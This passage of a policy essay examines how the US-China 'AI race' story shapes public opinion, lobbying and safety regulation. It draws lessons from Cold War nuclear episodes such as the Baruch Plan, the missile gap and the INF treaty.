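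People can want both to lead and to slow down, because if two countries slow down by the same amount, the one in front stays in front. In terms of the two-player games, people who say they want to lead would rather see A ahead than B, while those who say they want to slow down prefer care to racing, usually without knowing what B will do. Someone can hold both views and be happiest if both sides are careful.

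Respondents can also easily call several goals important if they don't have to rank them. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. The voters Change Research surveyed had a similar order of priorities. In an earlier survey, in March 2025, majorities wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

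If voters meant what they told Change Research, most of them don't think a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as an AI disaster, which would put them well below 1 on the enmity scale. But they may have been imagining better Chinese chatbots rather than Chinese military dominance, and a question about military dominance might have had a different result.

People can also support both a deal with China and pressure on it. China Brief's *Survey* cites two American polls from late 2023 by the AI Policy Institute. In one, 59% supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and in the other, 71% disapproved of the chip company Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. A politician could quote either poll as proof of what the public wants.

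### Differences between parties and generations

Republicans care more than Democrats about winning the AI race. In the Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said that American leadership was extremely or very important. About three-quarters of Democrats in the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times thought that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But Swartz found that more Republican voters wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned the possibility of losing the lead to China.

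The age gap is bigger. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important to lead, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Party positions on AI may not be deeply rooted. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans with similar incomes, education and other characteristics did. Republicans now seem to be the more supportive party, although the survey questions have changed, so the results aren't directly comparable. One possible reason is that voters follow the politicians they trust, in which case a story told by a president could matter much more than a paragraph in a survey. The polls can't show whether this is happening or whether voters are choosing politicians who already agree with them.

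Believing that their country is behind doesn't seem to be enough to make people want to race. In a Pew survey, 36% of Americans said that China was more advanced in AI, while 12% said that the United States was. Women were more likely than men to think that China was ahead (41% to 31%), but less likely to think it very important for the United States to lead (36% to 50%).

### Opinion in China and elsewhere

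Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature influenced people's choices.

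Across all seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but by too little to rule out chance. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Any major agreement would have to include China and the United States, but respondents in neither country clearly preferred international rules.

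Rivalry could be the reason. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that opinion on trade and the environment also tends to follow a country's competitive position. However, nobody in the study read a message about a race, and people in a powerful country may instead feel less need for other countries' help. People who prefer national rules might also still support a narrow agreement with a rival.

Surveys of Chinese opinion on this question are scarce. In April 2024, researchers writing in China Brief surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious. About 61% disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. But 43% opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, while 35% supported one. Only 17% thought that AI could eventually threaten the human race.

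These students seem to want cooperation without being very afraid of the technology. In the models of a pause between states, fear of a catastrophe is a large part of why states agree to one, so the students' support might not extend to an agreement that slowed China down. They may also have been cautious about what they said. Their answers were anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and support for cooperation matches the Chinese government's position. The question about a threat to humanity was less political, so those answers are probably more candid.

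Wording also affects survey answers in China. The Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, found that only 27% of its Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. But 91% supported making an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for large models used in social services.

Warning people that AI is dangerous may not make them want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China and the United States, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of using it in the military. The researchers had expected the opposite. Some people may want their own army to have a dangerous technology because it is dangerous. This finding is only a correlation, whereas Zhang and Dafoe assigned their messages at random. However, their warning was specifically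 about war and accidents, and a vaguer one could have a different effect.

### From public opinion to policy

Governments and companies decide how fast to build AI, and they can ignore the public for a long time. Donald Trump has opposed slowing down, because of China, although most Americans think AI is moving too fast and 67% disapprove of his handling of AI. Decision-makers may also have different preferences from the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people with high incomes, high education levels and managerial or professional jobs still put safety first, but less strongly than everyone else. But these people aren't a sample of ministers and chief executives, and no survey here shows how those leaders would react to a message about a rival.

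A paragraph in a survey is also a weak substitute for a story that people hear for years. Zhang and Dafoe's participants read theirs once and answered straight away, and even those who got no message had been reading news about China for years. The lack of an effect could mean that such stories don't persuade people, or that everyone who could be persuaded already had been. One result from RAND's survey may help explain which is true. People who knew more about AI thought it more important for America to lead, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND suggests that this worry comes from people's wider view of China, which they would have formed before anyone asked them about AI.

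## How AI came to be described as a contest between good and bad sides

Researchers began warning about the language of an AI race soon after it became popular. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about AI as a race from the risks of actually racing, which include cutting corners on safety and starting a conflict. In slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed a third worry, "What if race is won?"

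These dangers can occur separately. Talk of a race can disrupt negotiations between countries that aren't racing. The simulated developers in the evolutionary model raced without any talk of a race, and a country that won the race safely could still misuse its power.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that talk of an AI race reflected real changes, including competition between companies for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement that it wanted to lead in AI. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical and called the idea of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies and that the strongest versions of the China story come almost entirely from the West.

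### Counting the race frame

For the study *Mainframes*, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more parties. The articles came from the news agency Reuters and two American publications, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The researchers included phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent", as well as descriptions of a rivalry between two companies. They also recorded whether each article used the race frame to explain the state of the world, used it to argue for a change, or criticised it.

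The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most used the frame to explain rather than to argue for a change. The Americans who most often used it to argue for a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The foreigners who did so most often came from the French and Russian governments, although a search of English-language publications could easily miss what Chinese officials were saying.

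The 2015 peak is surprising because the phrase "AI arms race" was still rare then. In November 2018, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding reported in Foreign Affairs that the phrase had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. Both findings can be true because CSET counted every kind of competition, not just this phrase. Many of the newer pages may also have used the phrase to argue against it, as that article did.

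Neither count shows when people began to describe the race as good against bad. The phrase "battle for talent" describes a race without making a moral claim, but CSET's categories don't separate it from a warning about a wicked rival.

### From a commission to an action plan

The moral contrast is easier to follow in American policy. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In their 2021 final report, the commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" and that it was also a competition over values. According to Transformer, they wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial suppliers, and wanted tighter limits on exports of chipmaking equipment.

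Several people who had worked at CSET then helped design the export controls of October 2022. CSET's own researchers had written that the arms-race story "obscures more than it reveals", but someone can reject that metaphor and still want to keep advanced chips out of China.

After the release of ChatGPT, senior officials under Joe Biden worried that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. In his farewell address, quoted in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Biden linked the race to safety, warning that AI without safeguards could create new threats and saying that America, not China, must lead its development.

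Donald Trump continued to describe AI as a race with China but changed what winning meant. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the race to the moon. For Biden's officials, winning had meant denying China the best chips. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. Officials have therefore used the story that America must beat China to justify both restricting chip sales and expanding them.

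This kind of alarm can arise even when the other country's government isn't hostile. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan, a democracy and military ally, would overtake them in technology. In Detroit in 1982, two men beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death after one of them reportedly blamed people like him for lost jobs in the car industry.

Some scholars see the same fear of a technologically superior East in American talk about Chinese AI. They cite, for example, the American general Richard Moore, who said in 2023 that his country had a moral compass because its society was "Judeo-Christian", and that not everybody had one. If the rival's badness lies in its culture, no treaty or change of government can remove it.

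The comparison with Japan is limited because China is an authoritarian state and a military rival, which gives Americans separate reasons to worry about it. But the Japanese case suggests that a competitor's success can be enough to alarm people, and that they may add the moral reasons later.

### What companies wanted from the story

American companies were arguing that regulation would help China before most people had heard of large language models. In 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as a stunt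 to please the Chinese government.

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* traces similar arguments against privacy and competition rules. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, goes further in *AI Arms Race 2.0*, claiming that people with industry motives have been the main users of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s. That claim is hard to accept in full because CSET found that senators and defence officials were also among the main users.

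Other companies wanted government money. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was only a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Suppliers' warnings may have contributed, but AI also became much more useful in those years.

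In March 2025, companies sent the White House their suggestions for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. It told a clear good-versus-bad story, contrasting American AI "built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic also supported American dominance and faster deployment, but wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly.

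Companies also disagree about how to win the race, and their positions match their business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls.

Much of this history comes from a small group of critics. Transformer's article is based on a study its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim (Transformer's editor) and another researcher. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Readers can check the quotations and contracts, but the conclusion that the China story is mostly overstated comes from people who have argued against that story for years.

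### The story in Chinese official language

Chinese officials also describe a good side and a bad side. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' development. The United States had cut off China's access to advanced chips nine months earlier, so he was describing a real policy in hostile terms. Americans who call China authoritarian are similarly describing something real in hostile terms.

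China also objects to a few nations controlling how the world manages AI's risks, and calls AI safety a "global public good." *AI’s greatest risk*, an opinion column in the Inquirer, interprets this as a challenge to Western dominance. The principle is reasonable, since an AI disaster could hurt countries that had no part in building the technology. It also serves China's interests. China would probably have more influence in a body open to every country than in a group of American allies, and it could use the principle to argue against export controls.

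Chinese officials often compare AI to earlier technologies rather than to a race. The country's main economic planning agency has likened it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. No country won a race for electricity, so on this view AI is something to spread through the economy. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told Transformer that he rarely finds the heroic American story about reaching AGI in Chinese discussion. The comparison also suits a country short of advanced chips, because it avoids a contest that China might lose and makes American restrictions look like aggression.

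But China's leaders do talk about competition, especially at home. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China must "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology, urged officials to master high-end chips, and warned of "unprecedented risks". The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the official newspaper People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. Ministries and chip companies can use such language to justify requests for money.

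Abiri concludes that party leaders see a "zero-sum contest for national survival". This conclusion goes beyond the statements he quotes, which are about self-reliance and national strength. He acknowledges that Beijing's discussions are secret, so outsiders have to judge its intentions from speeches and changes to the rules.

Rendall and colleagues share Arbel and Tokson's worry that the story could become self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry among contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge University. But the order of events suggests that the United States and China were mostly reacting to each other's plans and policies. American alarm grew after China published its AI plan in 2017, and Zhang's speech followed the export controls.

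### Why people tell it

Some people tell the story because they believe it. In January 2025, reporters at Axios wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China, and that the officials were "unusually blunt in private". This is only moderately good evidence, because officials also use background conversations to influence the news. Their export controls are better evidence. The controls cost American chip companies business in China, and Nvidia opposed them, so a government that was only using China to help industry would have had little reason to choose them. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks also found that the idea came largely from officials and policy experts who saw AI as vital to national security and ideological competition.

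The best evidence for commercial interest is that Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry, and each company's conclusion would help it sell its products. This doesn't mean that either is lying. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and the fund reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion. He profited from his forecast, but someone who sincerely believed it would also have invested in it.

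*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of texts by leading AI executives, also considers the commercial rush into AI and the American government's talk of leadership. It reports that 18 of the 19 executives did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter of early 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and treats this as a sign that they rejected the safety movement's view. This is weak evidence, because an executive could worry about safety but think a pause was a bad idea, or decline to sign for many other reasons.

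A common enemy also helps people who otherwise disagree to form a coalition. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen says that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal helps get things done in Washington. Andreessen is not a neutral judge of his own persuasiveness, but Sacks, who criticises the practice, agrees that it works.

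A Senate hearing in May 2025 suggests that a shared enemy can unite politicians around a goal while leaving them as divided as before about policy. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". They could agree because neither statement specified what winning requires. Cruz argued against European-style regulation, while Democrats have tended to argue that well-designed safeguards would help America lead.

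Of the possible explanations, journalists' preference for conflict has the least evidence. Wired, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal all ran headlines about an AI arms race in 2017 or 2018. But CSET found that the competition frame's share of AI coverage fell after 2015 as reporting became more varied. If journalists simply preferred conflict, that share shouldn't have fallen. The study covers only the years before ChatGPT and didn't examine journalists' motives. Reporters may also be repeating a story they hear from the senators and executives they interview, rather than inventing it.

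### Whether the story stops safety rules

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that giving up oversight makes sense only if a lead would last, rules slow innovation a lot, and the extra speed helps national security more than the oversight would have. He disputes all three. Like Arbel and Tokson, he doubts that a lead would last, and he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

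A supporter of racing could use the same figures to argue the opposite, because even a short delay could erase such a small lead. Abiri's argument is stronger where rules cause little delay, and he cites companies that say clear rules make their work easier.

He also claims that linking AI leadership to national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", but the record so far is more mixed.

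California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. In 2024 Californians could read on a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, mainly objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. Opponents had also relied heavily on economic arguments, and because many of the affected companies were in California, a governor would have had reason to worry about local jobs regardless of China. The bill could easily have failed without the China argument.

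The story was no more decisive in the attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade association leader who called it "important in the race against China" and advertisements against letting China "get the upper hand". The House vote is poor evidence that these appeals persuaded anyone, because the moratorium was a small part of a huge budget bill. In July the Senate voted on the moratorium separately and removed it by 99 votes to 1. Some of the Republicans who had fought it were firmly anti-China, but they also wanted states to be able to protect children and artists.

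Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then California had enacted a narrower safety law, SB 53, and New York soon followed with its own. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes both laws as broadly similar in approach to Biden's policy, and the states' conflict with the federal government as unresolved.

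The China argument seems to have had more success in Washington, but mostly with people who already agreed with it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. But Trump had promised before the election to repeal the order, so R1 can't have been the reason. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and those objections would probably have been enough to get it repealed.

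China may have made a similar trade. In July 2023 its government published rules for generative AI that dropped a blanket licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that companies couldn't realistically meet, both of which had been in an earlier draft. Abiri cites scholars who connect this leniency to competition with the United States, although officials could also have wanted to help Chinese companies grow for purely economic reasons. The final rules kept the security assessments, the registration of algorithms and the requirement to respect "core socialist values". Beijing cares a great deal about political control, and a government that says it must loosen rules to win will probably loosen the ones it cares about least.

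Records of votes and vetoes don't show whether supporters of a safety rule weakened it in advance, or never proposed it because they expected to lose. In 2025 Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and a lawmaker who accepts that standard may leave a testing requirement out of the first draft. Money could also change who writes the drafts. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". To measure these effects, researchers would need to compare early drafts of bills with the final versions and ask the people who drafted them why each safety requirement disappeared.

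## What the nuclear and biological weapons record shows

Historians can often compare what countries believed about a rival's nuclear or biological weapons with what the rival was doing, because archives, memoirs and defectors have revealed much about the German, Soviet and American programs. Nobody outside the Chinese government can make that comparison for its secret AI plans. Six episodes from the weapons record give a rough test of the claim that hostile images of a rival speed up races and block agreements.

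### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of a fear that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme. He reasonably assumed that German physicists were as clever as his colleagues, but he also wrongly assumed that their government would decide to build a bomb. That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late to affect the war.

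British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that German work on an atomic bomb was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't treat this as final while some reports still contradicted it. In November 1944, American scientists following the Allied armies through Europe examined captured papers and laboratories and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

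The Americans continued their bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls that "the whole purpose" of his being at the Los Alamos laboratory had gone, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal Science, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Rotblat had talked to colleagues who also had doubts. The reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers.

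None of these reasons has much to do with Germany. Groves also saw the Soviet Union as a rival. Rotblat remembered him saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat wrote this down some forty years later, but Groves himself told a government hearing in 1954 that he had seen Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge.

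The belief that the Nazis were evil was accurate, and the mistake was about what they were building. But that belief affected how much proof Groves wanted. The worse a rival's victory would be, the smaller the risk needed to justify continuing the race, so a leader facing Hitler could reasonably continue despite evidence that would have reassured him about a milder enemy. Strong enmity can therefore prolong a race even if nobody exaggerates the rival's chances of winning.

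In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. But they argue that better intelligence might have made the project less necessary. The project took up 0.4% of American economic output in 1944, and without it Soviet spies would have had no American bomb secrets to steal, so the Soviet bomb would have come later.

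### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the members of a new United Nations commission that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He described the bomb as a danger to everyone and did not cast any country as the villain.

Baruch's plan drew on an earlier American report. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes it, an international authority would own and control all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the authority was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy the ones they had within three months, and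 work out the details of inspection separately.

Soviet leaders thought Baruch's plan would let foreigners survey their mines and factories while the Americans kept the bomb. They also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the new authority. American leaders thought Gromyko's plan would require them to destroy their main counterweight to the Soviet army in return for a promise from a closed country. President Truman told Baruch that the United States shouldn't "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

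Both sides had good reason to worry. Stalin had ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima and had spies inside the American one. The United States was still making bombs and exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. Whichever side made concessions first would be vulnerable until the other followed, which would have been a hard problem even for governments on good terms.

The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. The American government had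 given up whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946, and had little faith in the plan by the time Baruch presented it.

If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, kinder language wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Baruch's opening speech roughly followed Falcucci's advice about AI, which is to talk about what both countries stand to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American side.

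### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, and in October it launched the Sputnik satellite on a rocket of the same type. American intelligence agencies then had to guess how many missiles would follow. Their official estimates fell as the evidence improved:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
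| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 in place |

The real number of Soviet missiles in 1961 was about four. Belfield and Ruhl quote the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, who wrote that the 1961 estimate counted "exactly four" Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. The declassified September estimate gives the wider range in the table, so Ellsberg was probably remembering the photographs behind it or what analysts worked out later. But he was right that the United States was far ahead.

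Ellsberg recalled that the experts of the late 1950s thought they were in "a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". They had few photographs of Soviet territory, so they estimated what the Soviet Union could build. A government that expects its enemy to attack as soon as it can will easily assume that the enemy is building weapons as fast as it can. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reinforced this assumption by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

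Army and Navy officers feared communism as much as Air Force officers did, but they gave much lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers, so a hostile image of the Soviet Union can't explain the disagreement. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy also found the supposed missile gap useful in his 1960 election campaign.

As with the German bomb, the build-up outlasted the fear that had justified it. Satellite photographs ended the fear of a missile gap in 1961, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly announced how far ahead the United States was. The Soviet Union had more to fear once its rival knew it was behind, which may have been one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year.

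Belfield and Ruhl warn that AI is even more prone to false alarms, because a government can't easily verify a rival's software. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake an advance and get its rivals to waste effort trying to develop something nobody can build. In 2022 they saw little basis for talk of an "AI gap" with China, since the United States and its partners dominated chips, research and talent. Chinese models have since moved closer to American ones, so their reassurance is out of date. Their main advice is to gather good intelligence and assess it soberly. That doesn't require trusting Beijing, and they themselves call the Chinese Communist Party a real threat.

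But governments can also underestimate a rival. In the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared later American forecasts with what the Soviet Union built, and found that the forecasts had been too low for much of the 1960s. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020), written by a former Pentagon official, credits Wohlstetter with showing that the United States didn't start the arms race. An official who discounted every alarm because of the missile gap would have misjudged the Soviet buildup in the following decade.

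### When both sides would rather stop

Two countries can keep arming even when both would prefer to stop. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1993) calls one version of this a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side would most like both to reduce their arms and would least like to disarm while the other arms, but thinks the other would most like to be the only one with weapons.

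Suppose, for example, that developers A and B both have the payoffs of the assurance game, where mutual care is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 3. But each thinks the other has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 6. A therefore expects B to race whatever A does, so A races too, because racing gets it 2 and taking care would get it 0. B does the same. Both end up with 2, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right about the other's payoffs.

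In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed United States senators and "surrogate" Soviet elites, who stood in for the Soviet leaders he couldn't poll, and compared the results with both governments' public declarations. He concluded that the two sides were in a perceptual dilemma, in which each most wanted mutual reductions but thought the other most wanted superiority. Later he asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted, and their answers also fitted a perceptual dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma.

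This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. A senator has an obvious reason to tell a researcher that he would rather disarm than dominate, and surrogates for Politburo members may not have answered as the members would have. The Australians and Israelis could only report their impressions. By 1993, Plous himself thought the two governments' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and the perceptual dilemma fitted the later years better. So we can't infer from his surveys what Truman and Stalin wanted in 1946.

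If two rivals are in a perceptual dilemma, though, one of them can help by cooperating first. In a laboratory experiment, Plous (1987) compared copying the other player's moves with cooperating unconditionally at first and then copying. Starting with unconditional cooperation worked better in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense because a player who wants mutual restraint only needs to learn that the other wants it too.

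### Small steps in 1963

The psychologist Charles Osgood had already worked out how a government might do this. He called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension reduction, or GRIT, and published it in 1962. It works roughly as follows:

1. A government announces that it will take a series of small conciliatory steps and invites its rival to respond with steps of its own.
2. It takes the first steps on schedule, even without a response, and chooses ones its rival can check.
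3. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself and answers any attempt to exploit its restraint.
4. If its rival reciprocates, it takes bigger steps.

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. In the same speech he called communism "profoundly repugnant", but said that no social system was "so evil that its people must be considered as lacking in virtue". Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link that month. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

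The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this the "Kennedy experiment", but without a control group we can't tell how much Kennedy's approach contributed to the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958. Before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had also agreed to host new talks. The treaty's scope depended on what each side could verify. Each country could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance, but the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil to tell some underground tests from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on how many. So they left underground tests out of the treaty and continued them for decades.

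The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that American restraint has often failed to produce restraint in others. Opponents of missile defence promised in the 1960s and 1970s that holding back would end the growth of Soviet missile forces, but the Soviet Union kept deploying new missiles after the two countries limited missile defences in 1972. The institute also says that Russia has not matched American restraint on nuclear testing. These are fair objections to unconditional restraint. Under Osgood's method, a government stops making concessions when its rival doesn't reciprocate, although it must be able to tell whether the rival has done so.

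### Reagan and the evil empire

President Ronald Reagan gave an unusually clear example of good-versus-bad framing on 8 March 1983, when he told a convention of evangelical Christians that the Soviet Union was an "evil empire". He warned them against calling the arms race a "giant misunderstanding" and so removing themselves from "the struggle between right and wrong and good and evil".

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without realising it, though several historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever thought an attack was imminent. Reagan's speech can't have started the fear, because Soviet intelligence officers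 had been watching for signs of a surprise attack since 1981. The United States was also about to station missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes.

A few days after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them, "without being in any way soft on them", that nobody intended to do it. He noticed the other side's fear, which people sure of their own goodness often miss, without changing his mind about communism.

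In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which their countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total. They signed it before their moral quarrel was over. Six months earlier, Reagan had stood in Berlin and demanded that Gorbachev tear down the wall. He took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" only in May 1988, when a reporter in Moscow asked about it and he said he had been talking about another era.

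Verification made this possible. Inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases, watched it destroy its missiles, and kept a permanent watch outside one of its factories. Banning the whole class of missiles made cheating easier to spot, because finding a single one would prove a violation. Soviet governments had resisted such inspections for decades, but Gorbachev accepted them. Reagan often quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and the inspections were thorough enough that he needed little trust.

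The agreement had other causes too. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and more on reviving the Soviet economy. Supporters of a hard line argue that the new American missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. This is plausible, though Soviet negotiators first reacted by walking out of the talks. Reagan was also personally horrified by nuclear war. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that becomes more afraid of a technology can accept restraint without improving its opinion of its rival, and Reagan comes close to fitting this.

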